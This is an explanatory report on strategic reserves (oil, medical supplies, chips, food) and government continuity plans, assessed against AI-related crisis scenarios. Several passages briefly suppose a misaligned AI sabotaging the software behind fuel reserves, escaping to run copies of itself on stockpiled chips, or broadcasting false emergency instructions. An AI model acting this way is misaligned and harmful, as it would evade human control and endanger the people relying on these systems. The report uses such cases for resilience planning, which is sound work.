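The size of a reserve limits how long it can last, and its maximum release rate limits how much of a shortage it can fill each day. Days of cover are the size of the reserve divided by the daily shortfall. A hospital that stores 3,000 litres of diesel and burns 1,000 litres a day when mains power fails has three days of cover. If its pump can deliver only 500 litres a day, the fuel lasts six days but meets only half of the hospital's daily need.

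The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which stores crude oil in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana, has the same two limits on a far larger scale. In February 2026 it held 415.4 million barrels and could release at most 4.4 million a day, according to Al Jazeera's *Strategic oil release may calm markets but cannot fix Hormuz disruption*. The oil needed about 13 days to reach the market after a presidential order. At the maximum rate, the reserve would have run out in 94 days. It could have covered less than half of a shortage of 10 million barrels a day, however much oil it held.

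Official figures often divide a country's stock by its total daily use, which can mislead because few crises cut off all supply. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, models a 90% closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman through which most Gulf oil leaves by sea. In the model, Japan loses 84% of its crude supply and Germany less than 8%. A stock equal to 30 days of demand would therefore last Japan about five weeks and Germany more than a year. Japan's actual stock, equal to 183 days of demand, would last 31 weeks.

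The model does not let importers change suppliers, so real stocks would probably last longer. More generally, a larger stock in the model delays a shortage, but trade routes and production capacity determine whether one occurs. A reserve is worth having if somebody can restore the supply, or learn to live without it, before the stock runs out.

### The 2026 oil release

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped. On 11 March the 32 member countries of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, their sixth joint release since 1974. The largest earlier release was 182.7 million barrels, in 2022. The strait had carried about 20 million barrels a day in 2025, so the release equalled about 20 days of normal flow.

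Analysts immediately warned that the daily pace would matter at least as much as the total. Even 100 million barrels released in a month would supply only 3.3 million a day, according to Business Day's *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices* (2026). The US government expected to deliver its share of 172 million barrels over about 120 days, according to Offshore Technology, which works out to 1.4 million a day.

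The oil came out more slowly than this. In May the countries together were releasing 2.5 million barrels a day, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). Flow through the strait had dropped to an average of 2.7 million barrels a day, so the release filled about a seventh of the gap. The US government lent its oil to companies, which did not agree to borrow the last 40 million barrels until late October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). The caverns could have delivered the whole American share in 39 days at their maximum rate, so pumping capacity alone cannot explain a delay of more than seven months.

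The release's effect on prices is hard to isolate. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose about 15% after the announcement, according to Al Jazeera's *Why a historic release of oil reserves may not tame surging prices*, but traders were also reacting to the war and might have bid prices higher without the release. One measure of North Sea crude peaked at $144 in early April, more than double its pre-war level. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that oil then mostly cost between $90 and $110 until mid-June. After the United States and Iran announced an agreement on 14 June and the strait partly reopened, the price fell almost to its pre-war level within weeks.

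*Fueling Inflation Risks* (Baumeister, Clark and Huber, 2026) estimates what happens to oil prices when such a buffer runs out. It uses a model of the oil market with data up to February 2026, and assumes that world stocks fall to their all-time low by the end of June and stay there for a year. In the model, the price stays just below $100 while stocks are draining, then climbs to about $166 by mid-2027. By the end of that year, there is a 28% chance that it exceeds $200.

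Events were milder than this deliberate worst case. Oil cost about $125 a barrel in October, compared with $140 in the model. According to Cui (2026), in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, world stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels since the war began. That is about 6% of the 8.2 billion barrels in storage beforehand.

The release was only one of several reasons for that. World demand fell by almost 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter. China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May, helped by oil it had stored earlier, and Saudi Arabia sent an extra 3 million a day through a pipeline to the Red Sea. Each of these was larger than the emergency release in May. The IEA coordinates such releases and has some interest in presenting them as a success, but its director called this one a short-term measure and said reopening the strait was the most important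 solution.

The closure also went on much longer than 20 days. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) calculates that the partial closure up to 15 August was equivalent to 4.2 months of full closure, measured by the oil that passed through the strait. Counting oil that Gulf producers exported by other routes reduces this to 2.7 months, still about four times the cover the release provided.

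Much of the stock was also in the wrong form. All of the American contribution was crude, and refined fuels made up only 125 million of the 426 million barrels that members eventually pledged, according to the IEA. By October the worst shortage was of diesel. Abnett and Hansen (2026) reported in *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* that wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and that diesel had reached record prices in many markets. Releasing crude does little to relieve a diesel shortage when refineries are the bottleneck. Member governments still held more than 200 million barrels of diesel, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026), and agreed to give it priority where they could.

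Refilling the US oil reserve will take years. On 27 November it held 270.5 million barrels, just above its record low of 1982, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). In March the energy secretary had promised to put back about 200 million barrels within a year. Baumeister and colleagues now say companies should have returned that amount, including a premium for the loan, by 2028. They also note that reserves fill at about a sixth of the speed at which they drain. Filling the caverns the first time took more than 30 years, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026).

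World oil stocks rose by 52 million barrels in October, but the increase was in oil at sea, and stocks on land kept falling. The United States began the war with its reserve at 58% of authorised capacity because it had replaced too little of the oil it released in the 2022 crisis. If an AI-related crisis came in 2027, the American reserve might last about 60 days at the maximum release rate instead of 94.

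### Drugs for one disease, masks for many

A stockpiled medicine is even more likely to be the wrong kind, since an antiviral drug usually works on only one family of viruses. Britain spent about £424 million on the influenza drug Tamiflu in the years before COVID-19, but it did not work against the coronavirus. Even against influenza, it shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, according to a 2014 review by the research network Cochrane.

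The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concentrated on influenza. Officials had planned mainly to cope with illness and deaths, and had given much less thought to stopping a new virus from spreading. They had no system ready for mass testing and contact tracing, for example. The government largely abandoned the strategy once the pandemic arrived.

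The inquiry accepted that influenza deserved priority but criticised planners for preparing for little else. It also said they should stop relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Officials had warning, since they had rehearsed an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2016.

Britain's stock of protective equipment was more useful than its antivirals, but planners had stocked it for influenza too. It contained no surgical gowns, although in June 2019 government advisers had recommended adding them, and hospitals nearly ran out of gowns in April 2020. The United States handed out about 85 million disposable N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, during the 2009 influenza pandemic and failed to replace most of them before COVID-19 arrived.

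Reusable respirators avoid much of this trouble. They have a rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters, and builders and factory workers have worn them for decades. If 100,000 health workers each use four disposable masks a day, a stock of 10 million masks lasts 25 days. A stock of 100,000 reusable respirators, with spare filters, could protect the same workers for many months. In 2020 Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, gave its staff reusable respirators and cut its use of disposable N95s by about 95%.

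These respirators also work when nobody knows what the disease is. A filter catches particles physically, so a virus designed with AI help to escape vaccines and drugs still has to get through the same fibres. This is the main argument for buying respirators before anyone knows which pathogen to expect. The best common grade stops at least 99.97% of test particles, compared with 95% for an N95. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) calls for enough high-grade protection for the workers who maintain food, water, power and public order, so that society can keep functioning until researchers develop a vaccine.

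Respirators protect only against what people breathe in, and only if they fit and people put them on in time. A pathogen that spreads for months before making anyone ill could infect much of the population before people knew to wear them. Respirator stockpiles therefore need to be paired with a detection system, such as regular genetic sequencing of sewage.

A third kind of medical stock consists of ordinary medicines such as insulin and antibiotics. Planners can be confident that people will need these in any crisis that interrupts transport or manufacturing. Hospitals and pharmacies use these medicines every day, so they can issue the oldest packs first and replace them before they expire.

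### Chips and computing equipment

Oil stored in a cavern for 30 years is still usable. Computer chips keep working too, but newer ones soon do the same job for far less money and electricity. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors used for machine learning doubles about every two years. At that pace, chips bought four years ago provide a quarter of the computing power that the same money would buy today. If a rapid takeoff shortened the doubling time to six months, they would provide less than half a percent.

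Storing AI chips is therefore a poor way to keep up with the leading laboratories. It makes more sense as insurance for services that already run on these chips, in case a war or earthquake cuts off supplies from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows that older hardware can also become more valuable. AI data centres needed so much memory that manufacturers shifted production towards them, leaving less for phones and ordinary computers. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three largest makers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply bigger customers. Earlier that year, an older type of memory called DDR4 cost more than its faster successor for a time, because manufacturers were phasing it out while many machines still needed it. Existing equipment, such as a hospital scanner, can't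 use a newer component that doesn't fit.

Stocks of ordinary chips have already bought time for one carmaker. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips. When a worldwide shortage began to close car factories in early 2021, Toyota kept building cars while its rivals cut output. By September the shortage had outlasted the stock, and Toyota cut its planned production for the month by about 40%.

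Governments have started to buy AI computing power for public use, though not as an emergency reserve. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource both serve researchers day to day. A government could turn such machines into a reserve by deciding in advance which work would stop in a crisis and who could give the order. It might then use them to search for weaknesses in essential software or help design a vaccine.

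Another option is to copy the rule for commercial oil stocks. IEA members oblige companies to hold about 600 million barrels on top of what governments own. A similar rule could require cloud companies to hand over a share of their computing capacity in an emergency. The companies would replace ageing chips for commercial reasons, so the public would not end up owning a stockpile of obsolete ones. But the rule would help only if the companies cooperated and the networks still worked.

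### What reserves cost

The most obvious problem with reserves is spoilage. Untreated diesel starts to deteriorate within about a year, drugs expire, and the straps on disposable masks degrade. Rotation works well for diesel and insulin, which have everyday customers, but owners eventually have to throw away a drug that nobody takes until there is a pandemic.

However, buying nothing in advance can cost more. Britain's health department spent £12.1 billion on protective equipment in the financial year 2020–21, then wrote £8.7 billion off its value. Of that, £4.7 billion reflected a fall in market prices after the department had paid panic prices. The rest included defective, unsuitable and surplus equipment.

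Stock-building can also make a shortage worse if it starts too late. In Sanabria's model, when importers order extra oil as a precaution after the strait closes, the stocks of the four main Asian importers run out 17% to 25% sooner. In a second exercise, those four importers can order up to twice what they need while others cannot. Total deliveries do not fall, but the rest of the world receives 12% less than it would if everyone ordered only what they needed. Up to 12 countries or other points in the network have to ration their customers when they would otherwise have delivered in full, even though nothing has disrupted their own supply.

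Real governments acted similarly in 2026. In March, China told its refiners to stop exporting petrol, diesel and aviation fuel, according to Offshore Technology. In October, President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other rich countries released more of their own.

Reserves also affect prices outside a crisis. Baumeister and colleagues expect oil to stay expensive after shipping returns to normal, because of the purchases needed to rebuild stocks. Companies may also store less if they expect a release of public stocks whenever supplies are tight, in which case part of the public stock replaces private stock.

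The hardest drawback of reserves to measure is false assurance. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of readiness for epidemics, placed the United States first and Britain second. Both did badly in the pandemic that began within months. Ministers can take the same false assurance from a large number of barrels or doses unless somebody has tested how quickly the stock reaches the people who need it and whether it is what they need.

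### The stocks in each scenario

| Stock | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil in central stores | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Diesel close to its users | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
| Drugs for one disease | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Irrelevant |
| Reusable respirators and everyday medicines | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
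| AI chips | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned | Harmful |
| Spare parts for essential equipment | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |

If AI spreads slowly, the old hazards continue and most stocks keep their value. Governments would do best to correct the faults that recent crises exposed, by holding more diesel relative to crude, and more protection that works against many diseases relative to drugs for a single one. AI chips are the exception. Even at today's pace of progress they lose value too quickly to store, so a right to use machines already in operation is a better reserve.

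In a rapid takeoff, the value of a stockpile depends on whether better knowledge can replace it. AI might design a better antiviral in weeks and make stocks of the old one obsolete, but someone would still have to test the new drug and produce millions of doses. Spare manufacturing capacity and stored ingredients would therefore be a better drug reserve than finished pills. Fuel keeps its value because faster reasoning alone cannot clear sea mines, repair refineries or sail tankers. Ordinary components might become scarcer if companies racing to build data centres outbid hospitals for them.

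In a sudden misalignment crisis, a fuel reserve's location and simplicity matter more than its size. Operators need electricity to pump water into the American caverns and push the crude out, and the oil then has to pass through pipelines and refineries that depend on software. A hostile AI system could make the reserve useless by disabling any of these. A redesigned reserve would have manual controls, a way to confirm a release order without computer networks, and more of its stock as finished fuel in scattered tanks beside hospitals, water pumps and farms. Spare parts, including those for the power grid, need similar care, because new equipment with compromised software could let the attacker back in.

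AI chips are the worst reserve to hold because an escaped AI system could run copies of itself on them. Idle machines connected to a network would give the system more computing power while people were trying to take it away. Chips in sealed boxes are less dangerous, but their owner would have little reason to switch them on until people had regained control of the system.

Drugs for one disease would not help against a pathogen designed to resist them, though they would still treat the illness they were made for. Stocks of fuel, medicine and equipment would not help against gradual disempowerment, because shops and pharmacies may stay full throughout.

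## Can food reserves and backup food production carry a population through an AI-caused breakdown?

The world usually has four to seven months of food in storage, according to a figure cited in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023). If a crisis outlasts those stocks, people have to eat what farmers can grow during it. A food plan therefore needs stored food for the first months and a way to keep farming after that.

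### How a power cut becomes a food shortage

Supplying food takes electricity or fuel at nearly every step. Factories turn natural gas into nitrogen fertiliser, pumps water the fields, and diesel tractors sow and harvest them. Lorries take the grain to electric mills. Shops refrigerate food, reorder it over the internet and sell much of it by card. A long infrastructure failure can therefore empty a city's shops while a good harvest sits in silos a day's drive away.

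A capable AI system, or people using one, might cause such a failure by attacking power grids or releasing a disease that keeps essential staff at home. A government might also cut the power to stop an AI system it had lost control of.

Venezuela went through something similar on a smaller scale in March 2019, when most of the country lost power for days. Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) describes a small supermarket in the weeks that followed. The voltage was often too low to start the fridges, the generator broke down twice in three weeks, and telephone and internet faults reduced sales. Irrigation pumps also had less power, and farmers sowed only a third as much rice as the year before. The economy was already collapsing, so the blackouts explain only part of these problems.

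*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how a shortage spreads between the power grid, fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. It checks the model against those blackouts, then applies it to two disaster scenarios in the United States. After a cyberattack that takes weeks or months to repair, people eat much less, but there is probably still enough food for everyone if they share it equally. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that disables most of the grid for a year could cause famine.

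The model makes a strong assumption that food is shared equally. It also leaves out payments, so it may understate the harm from the cyberattack. Shops could have food that customers cannot pay for. Ration cards or permission to sell on credit would solve much of this problem if officials had printed the cards or agreed on the rules beforehand.

### Farming without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate how much farmers could grow if the whole world lost electricity and the industry that depends on it. They divide farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and look at wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. A statistical model relates the yield in each cell to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then reduce those inputs to what would be left after the disaster and use the model to predict the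 new yields.

In the first year, electric irrigation pumps stop but tractors keep running on stored diesel. Farmers have roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and they slaughter most livestock for food. From the second year, they have no fuel, factory fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only fertiliser.

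| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

First-year losses range from 15% to 37%, and later losses from 35% to 48%. Rich farming regions lose the most because they use the most inputs, and parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%. Yields in Africa fall by about 26% on average.

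The true losses would probably be larger than the model predicts. It has no data on seed, and most maize farmers buy hybrid seed every year from companies that could no longer supply it. It also leaves out whether farmers know how to work with animals and could feed them. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60%. The model also implausibly predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect is due to mismatched datasets.

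The mild first year depends on diesel. Moersdorf and colleagues calculate that the world's stored diesel could run its farm machinery for over a year, leaving petrol for essential transport. But most heavy lorries also burn diesel. Nelson, Turchin and Denkenberger (2024), in *Wood Gasification*, count the fuel needed to transport food as well as to grow it, and find that stocks would last 195 days on average. If they are right, tractors in many places could stop before the next harvest. Both studies predate the 2026 oil crisis, which drained diesel stocks.

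Fuel would last longer if people used less of it and found substitutes. A wood gasifier heats wood with too little air to burn it fully, which produces a gas that can run an engine. Sweden converted tens of thousands of vehicles this way during the Second World War. Nelson and colleagues estimate that gasifiers, fuller use of each vehicle and smaller rations would together raise the average to 757 days, with a plausible range of 382 to 1,501. Smaller rations help most, because less food has to be grown and moved. Diesel still runs out first, since wood gas can replace only part of what a diesel engine burns.

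Countries that import food would depend on what exporters could spare. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, applied the later-year losses to a map of world trade in the same four crops. In their model, most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their imports. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest.

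The model assumes that a country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest, which likely overstates how much importers would receive. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If it loses 30% of its harvest, in the model it exports 21 tonnes and keeps 49. A real government would be more likely to keep all 70 and export nothing. Jehn and colleagues found that the trade network collapses if 10% to 20% of the most active exporters drop out, so a few export bans could do more damage than the fall in yields.

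### Storing grain or changing what people grow

A grain reserve lasts longer if some supply continues, so a reserve equal to nine months of normal consumption would cover a 45% shortfall for 20 months. After that the reserve is empty, and refilling it would mean taking grain from people who are already short of food. Building up a reserve of several years' consumption in advance would be expensive and could raise prices for people who are hungry now.

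Diverting crops from animal feed and fuel to people can release more food than most countries store. Of every 100 tonnes of cereals the world grows, people eat roughly 45, animals eat 35, and the other 20 go to fuel, industry, seed and waste. If the harvest fell by 40%, the remaining 60 tonnes would still cover the 45 that people now eat directly, but the other 15 would have to provide seed and make up for lost meat and milk. Slaughtering animals early would also supply meat, though only once.

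A biofuel plant can stop taking maize within days if the law and its contracts allow it. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small research charity, is lobbying for an American rule that would automatically pause biofuel production in a global food shock. The rule would cost little until it was triggered. But animal feed is often far from the people who would need it, and moving it takes the same lorries and diesel as moving any other food.

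Replacing industrial inputs takes longer to prepare for. Farmers could plant more beans and peas, which take nitrogen from the air, and spread wood ash, which supplies other nutrients but almost no nitrogen. They could also make hand tools from scrap and harness cattle to cars. Most farmers in rich countries have never done any of this, and beef and dairy cattle are not bred to pull ploughs. Training people and breeding draught animals would take years. Written instructions would cost little to produce, but they would need to be tested first on people with no experience.

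*Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* concludes that non-industrial strategies could feed the world several times over. Pre-industrial farming produced about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year. At that yield, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would provide about 240 kilograms per person, enough for everyone to live on but with little to spare for seed and waste. Producing more depends on clearing new land, growing more productive crops such as potatoes, and finding new foods such as protein pressed from leaves, none of which anyone has tried on the necessary scale.

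People would also need to know that a plan existed. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) proposes ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print instructions, all with their own power. The paper estimates that this system would cost $5 million and put 80% of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver. It would be good value even if it cost several times more.

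### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

Switzerland has kept food reserves since the Cold War, and private firms own and manage most of them. The government leaves supply to these firms and intervenes only if they cannot cope, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply's *Report on Strategic Stockpiling 2023* (2023). It does decide which goods firms must hold and how much of each. About 280 firms held compulsory stocks of food, fuel, medicine or industrial goods at the end of 2025, according to the office's *Strategic stockpiling*.

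The food stocks cover three to four months of normal demand. They include wheat, rice, sugar, cooking oil and coffee. The Federal Office lists 55,000 tonnes of sugar, or about 6 kilograms per resident. Firms also store fertiliser and animal feed, so the system protects some of the next harvest as well as the current food supply. According to the office's 2026 figures, at least half of the high-energy feed stock must be soft wheat, which people can eat if food runs short.

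About 100 firms, such as flour mills, receive compensation for holding Switzerland's food reserves. Swissinfo puts the cost at 7 francs per resident a year, or a little over 60 million francs nationwide. Mills use and replace the grain in their ordinary business.

When low water on the Rhine and the Danube delayed imports in 2026, the Swiss government let firms draw on up to 20% of their reserves of protein-rich feed, about 16,000 tonnes, from 1 September until the end of February 2027 (Swissinfo, *Swiss farmers draw on fodder reserves*). This shows that the rules work, but not whether they would work in a blackout, because the release was small and roads, telephones and banks were all working.

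Other northern countries are building larger reserves. Finland raised its emergency grain stock from six months' supply to nine, according to its National Emergency Supply Agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed* (2023). A levy, mainly on electricity use, funds the country's emergency stocks of all kinds and should raise about €66 million in 2026, according to the agency's *Funding* page. Sweden wants to store enough food to give each of its 10.6 million people 3,000 calories a day for a year, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world has started stockpiling food again* (2026). That would be roughly 3.4 million tonnes if it were all wheat. Norway is starting with much less, 30,000 tonnes, or about 5 kilograms per person.

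Grain reserves that last a few months suit the food shocks that countries have had. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* that the typical country's crop production fell by about 30% in its worst year between 1961 and 2023, while world production rarely fell by more than 5%. A country with such reserves could therefore expect to buy the rest of its food abroad, but not if infrastructure failed worldwide.

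### Is food a better investment than AI safety?

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues asked whether a donor would do more good by preparing for a loss of industry than by paying for research to make AI safe. They measure both by how much of humanity's long-term future a dollar protects, since a collapse from which people never recovered would cost every later generation. For a loss of industry, the main calculation is roughly:

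benefit per dollar = yearly chance of the disaster × share of the future it would destroy × share of that loss prevented × years the preparation lasts ÷ cost

One version of the estimate relies partly on a 2018 poll at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money. Its average inputs are a 0.3% yearly chance of catastrophe, a loss of 16% of humanity's future if one happens, a 40% reduction in that loss and 25 years of use. Multiplied together, they imply that the programme would save nearly 0.5% of humanity's future for about $30 million. The other version uses the judgement of one of the researchers, the philosopher Anders Sandberg. His averages are a 0.09% yearly chance, a 7% loss, a 3% reduction and 20 years of use, which imply a saving of less than 0.004% for $50 million.

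A computer then drew thousands of random values from the plausible range for each input. The "confidence" is the share of draws in which food preparedness did more good per dollar than AI safety.

| Money spent on preparation | Average benefit relative to AI safety, poll version | Confidence | Average benefit relative to AI safety, Sandberg's version | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2021 | 5,000 times | Over 99% | 20 times | 99% |
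| The whole programme, on average | 100 times | 95% | 0.2 times | 76% |
| The programme's last dollar | 20 times | 88% | 0.05 times | 50% |

Food preparation can have a high confidence figure and still be the worse choice on average. In Sandberg's version, the whole programme beats AI safety in 76% of draws but does only a fifth as much good on average, because AI safety does enormous good in a few draws. Similarly, a bet that always pays $2 usually beats one that pays $1 nine times in ten and $100 otherwise, but the second bet pays nearly $11 on average. A donor who wants to do the most expected good should compare the averages, and Sandberg's averages favour food only for the early dollars.

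Those early dollars look so valuable because hardly anyone had spent money on the problem. Under the models' assumptions, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total already spent. That total was under $100,000 for a loss of industry, compared with an expected $3 billion for AI safety. On Sandberg's inputs, food's lead would disappear once total spending on it passed about $2 million. ALLFED published 16 papers in 2025, so spending may already have passed that point, though much of ALLFED's work concerns other disasters and it had to halve its budget that year.

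The AI side of the comparison is out of date. In 2021 the paper described existing AI as generally limited to single tasks, such as playing *Jeopardy!*, but by 2026 AI agents were doing research tasks on their own. If transformative AI is close, equipment meant to last 20 years may have only five years to be useful before AI changes the world, and Sandberg's ratio for the next dollar would fall from 20 to 5. But better AI also makes an attack on power grids more likely, which strengthens the case for food. The models treat the two dangers as separate, so they include no estimate for an AI system that causes the loss of industry, or for people who cut the power to stop one.

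The researchers also have a stake in the answer. David Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED and also co-wrote the blackout, yield, fuel and trade studies described above. The poll respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject. Half of them chose the highest range for the damage, 10% to 100% of humanity's future, which was entered in the model as 30%.

Denkenberger and colleagues reply to some of this in the paper. Two of the four had also published on AI safety, and they sought outside opinions because of their connection to the field. AI safety became the better use of the next dollar only when they made four inputs pessimistic at once in Sandberg's version, and seven in the other. But they varied only the food inputs, not the AI ones. Their best point is that food preparation does not have to beat AI safety to deserve funding.

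*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), a companion paper on disasters that block sunlight, reports 98% to 99% confidence that the next dollar is more cost-effective when spent on resilient foods than on AI safety. Resilient foods are those people could produce when ordinary crops fail, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The paper also says that the real confidence is much lower, because humanity's long-run path is extremely difficult to predict. The same caution applies to the infrastructure models. They give good reason to spend a few million dollars on radios, tested instructions and plans, but little reason to move large sums away from AI safety.

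### Food in each scenario

| Measure | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves of grain and other staples | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Plans to divert feed and biofuel crops | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Manual farming tools and instructions | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value |
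| Factory-made resilient foods | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Irrelevant |

If AI spreads slowly, disasters unrelated to it will still threaten food supplies for decades. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasts that put the chance of a nuclear war this century above 10%, and gives the same figure for a volcanic eruption large enough to change the climate. A reserve on the Swiss model is cheap protection against smaller shocks, and governments would have decades to test ways of growing food after larger ones.

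A rapid takeoff might make food abundant. AI could breed better crops, run farms with few workers and find cheaper ways to make protein in factories, so building many such factories to today's designs would be a mistake. But cheap food can still fail to reach people. A highly automated supply chain may hold only a few days of stock, and one software fault could stop deliveries to thousands of shops at once. People who have lost their wages may be unable to buy even cheap food. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people's inability to buy food was the main cause of the Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to three million people died although the food supply was not unusually low. A reserve could therefore be smaller than today's, but it would need to be closer to people's homes, and people would need a right to draw on it whether or not they had a job.

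If a misaligned system disables the grid, Switzerland has an advantage because its stocks are spread among many firms, but those firms presumably track them by computer and mill the grain with electric machines. A redesigned reserve would have paper records, some hand-powered or diesel mills, fuel beside the silos and ration cards already in local offices. The order to divert feed should take effect under rules agreed in advance, in case ministers cannot reach the farmers. Listeners need a way to check who sent radio instructions, since a hostile system could broadcast false ones. Food in people's cupboards is the only kind that needs no delivery, and even two weeks' worth would give officials time to organise the rest.

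Factories would stop producing food when the power failed, while hand tools and printed instructions would become more valuable the longer the failure lasted. Under gradual disempowerment, nine months of grain would only postpone hunger if AI systems outbid people for farmland. Secure rights to land and water would protect people better than stored grain.

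## Would continuity-of-government plans work in an AI crisis?

Governments write continuity plans so that in a disaster officials can still order a release of oil or food, and staff can still carry out the order. A state needs both continuity of government, which protects the constitutional system, and continuity of operations, which keeps each agency working. As the Congressional Research Service points out in *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)*, much of the recovery from any disaster depends on a working government to fund and oversee it.

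### The parts of a plan

The American continuity rules are detailed and largely public. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets minimum requirements for the whole executive branch.

To follow the directive, an agency that pays pensions would first list its essential functions, which are the tasks it cannot put off, such as sending monthly payments. It would then work out which people, equipment, data and buildings each function needs.

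Next, the agency writes an order of succession, which lists at least three posts whose holders can take over if its head is unavailable. Listing posts instead of people keeps the order valid when someone resigns. The largest agencies must include at least one successor who works in a different place from the head. Successors also need a delegation of authority, which is a written statement of what they may decide, when that power starts and ends, and whether they can pass it on.

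If an agency's headquarters burns down, selected staff have 12 hours to get its essential functions running at an alternate site, where they may have to stay for 30 days. The agency can also hand the work to staff in another region, which planners call devolution. FEMA encourages agencies to spread their work across several regions all the time, so that a fire at one site doesn't stop it.

Wherever staff end up, they need the agency's essential records (often called vital records). Some are instructions for staff, such as the emergency plan, and others protect people's rights, such as payroll and pension files. A packet at each alternate site lists the records' locations and the keys, passwords and equipment needed to read them. For protected communications, staff try four methods in order until one works, such as the office network, mobile phones, satellite phones and then radio. The last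 part of the plan is reconstitution, the return to normal work in the repaired building or a new one.

President Biden signed a new National Continuity Policy the day before he left office in January 2025. Two months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) required officials to review it and other continuity policies within 180 days. The order also required a resilience strategy within 90 days, but it came out about a year late. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) sensibly calls for command to be spread across the country and linked by secure communications. But it mentions AI only as a technology to build and adopt, and it directs planners to avoid "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", so officials could easily dismiss a loss of control over AI as speculative.

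Experienced staff have also left. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before. FEMA officials said the agency had lost institutional knowledge as a result.

### What happened on 11 September 2001

Cold War planners feared "decapitation", a Soviet nuclear strike that would kill the president, the cabinet and Congress together. They built bunkers, including one for Congress beneath a hotel in West Virginia, and trained crews to keep the president in the air. Civilian departments seldom practised their own plans and let them decay after the Cold War, according to *Shadow Government Is at Work in Secret*, a 2002 newspaper report. Officials told its reporters that the government first activated a continuity plan on 11 September 2001.

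Some of the continuity-of-government plans worked on September 11, 2001. Helicopters began moving officials out of Washington within hours. President Bush was in Florida that morning, and by about 3:15 p.m. he was holding a secure video conference with his advisers from an air base in Nebraska.

Communications were much worse before the president got there. His press secretary, Ari Fleischer, recalled in the Miller Center oral history *You're authorized to go to DEFCON 3* that telephone calls from Air Force One cut out and its televisions picked up a signal only near large cities. At the first stop, an air base in Louisiana, the room staff had proposed for the president's statement had no telephones or electrical outlets, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*.

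People had trouble following the plan too. Eric Edelman, an adviser to Vice President Cheney, had a badge identifying him as continuity staff but did not know where the bunker under the White House was. Guards stopped him several times on his way there to deliver advice that Cheney should move to a site outside the city. In the Miller Center's *It's Too Much Time to Lose* (2026), Edelman recalls that Cheney refused because the move would have cut him off from the president for 45 minutes.

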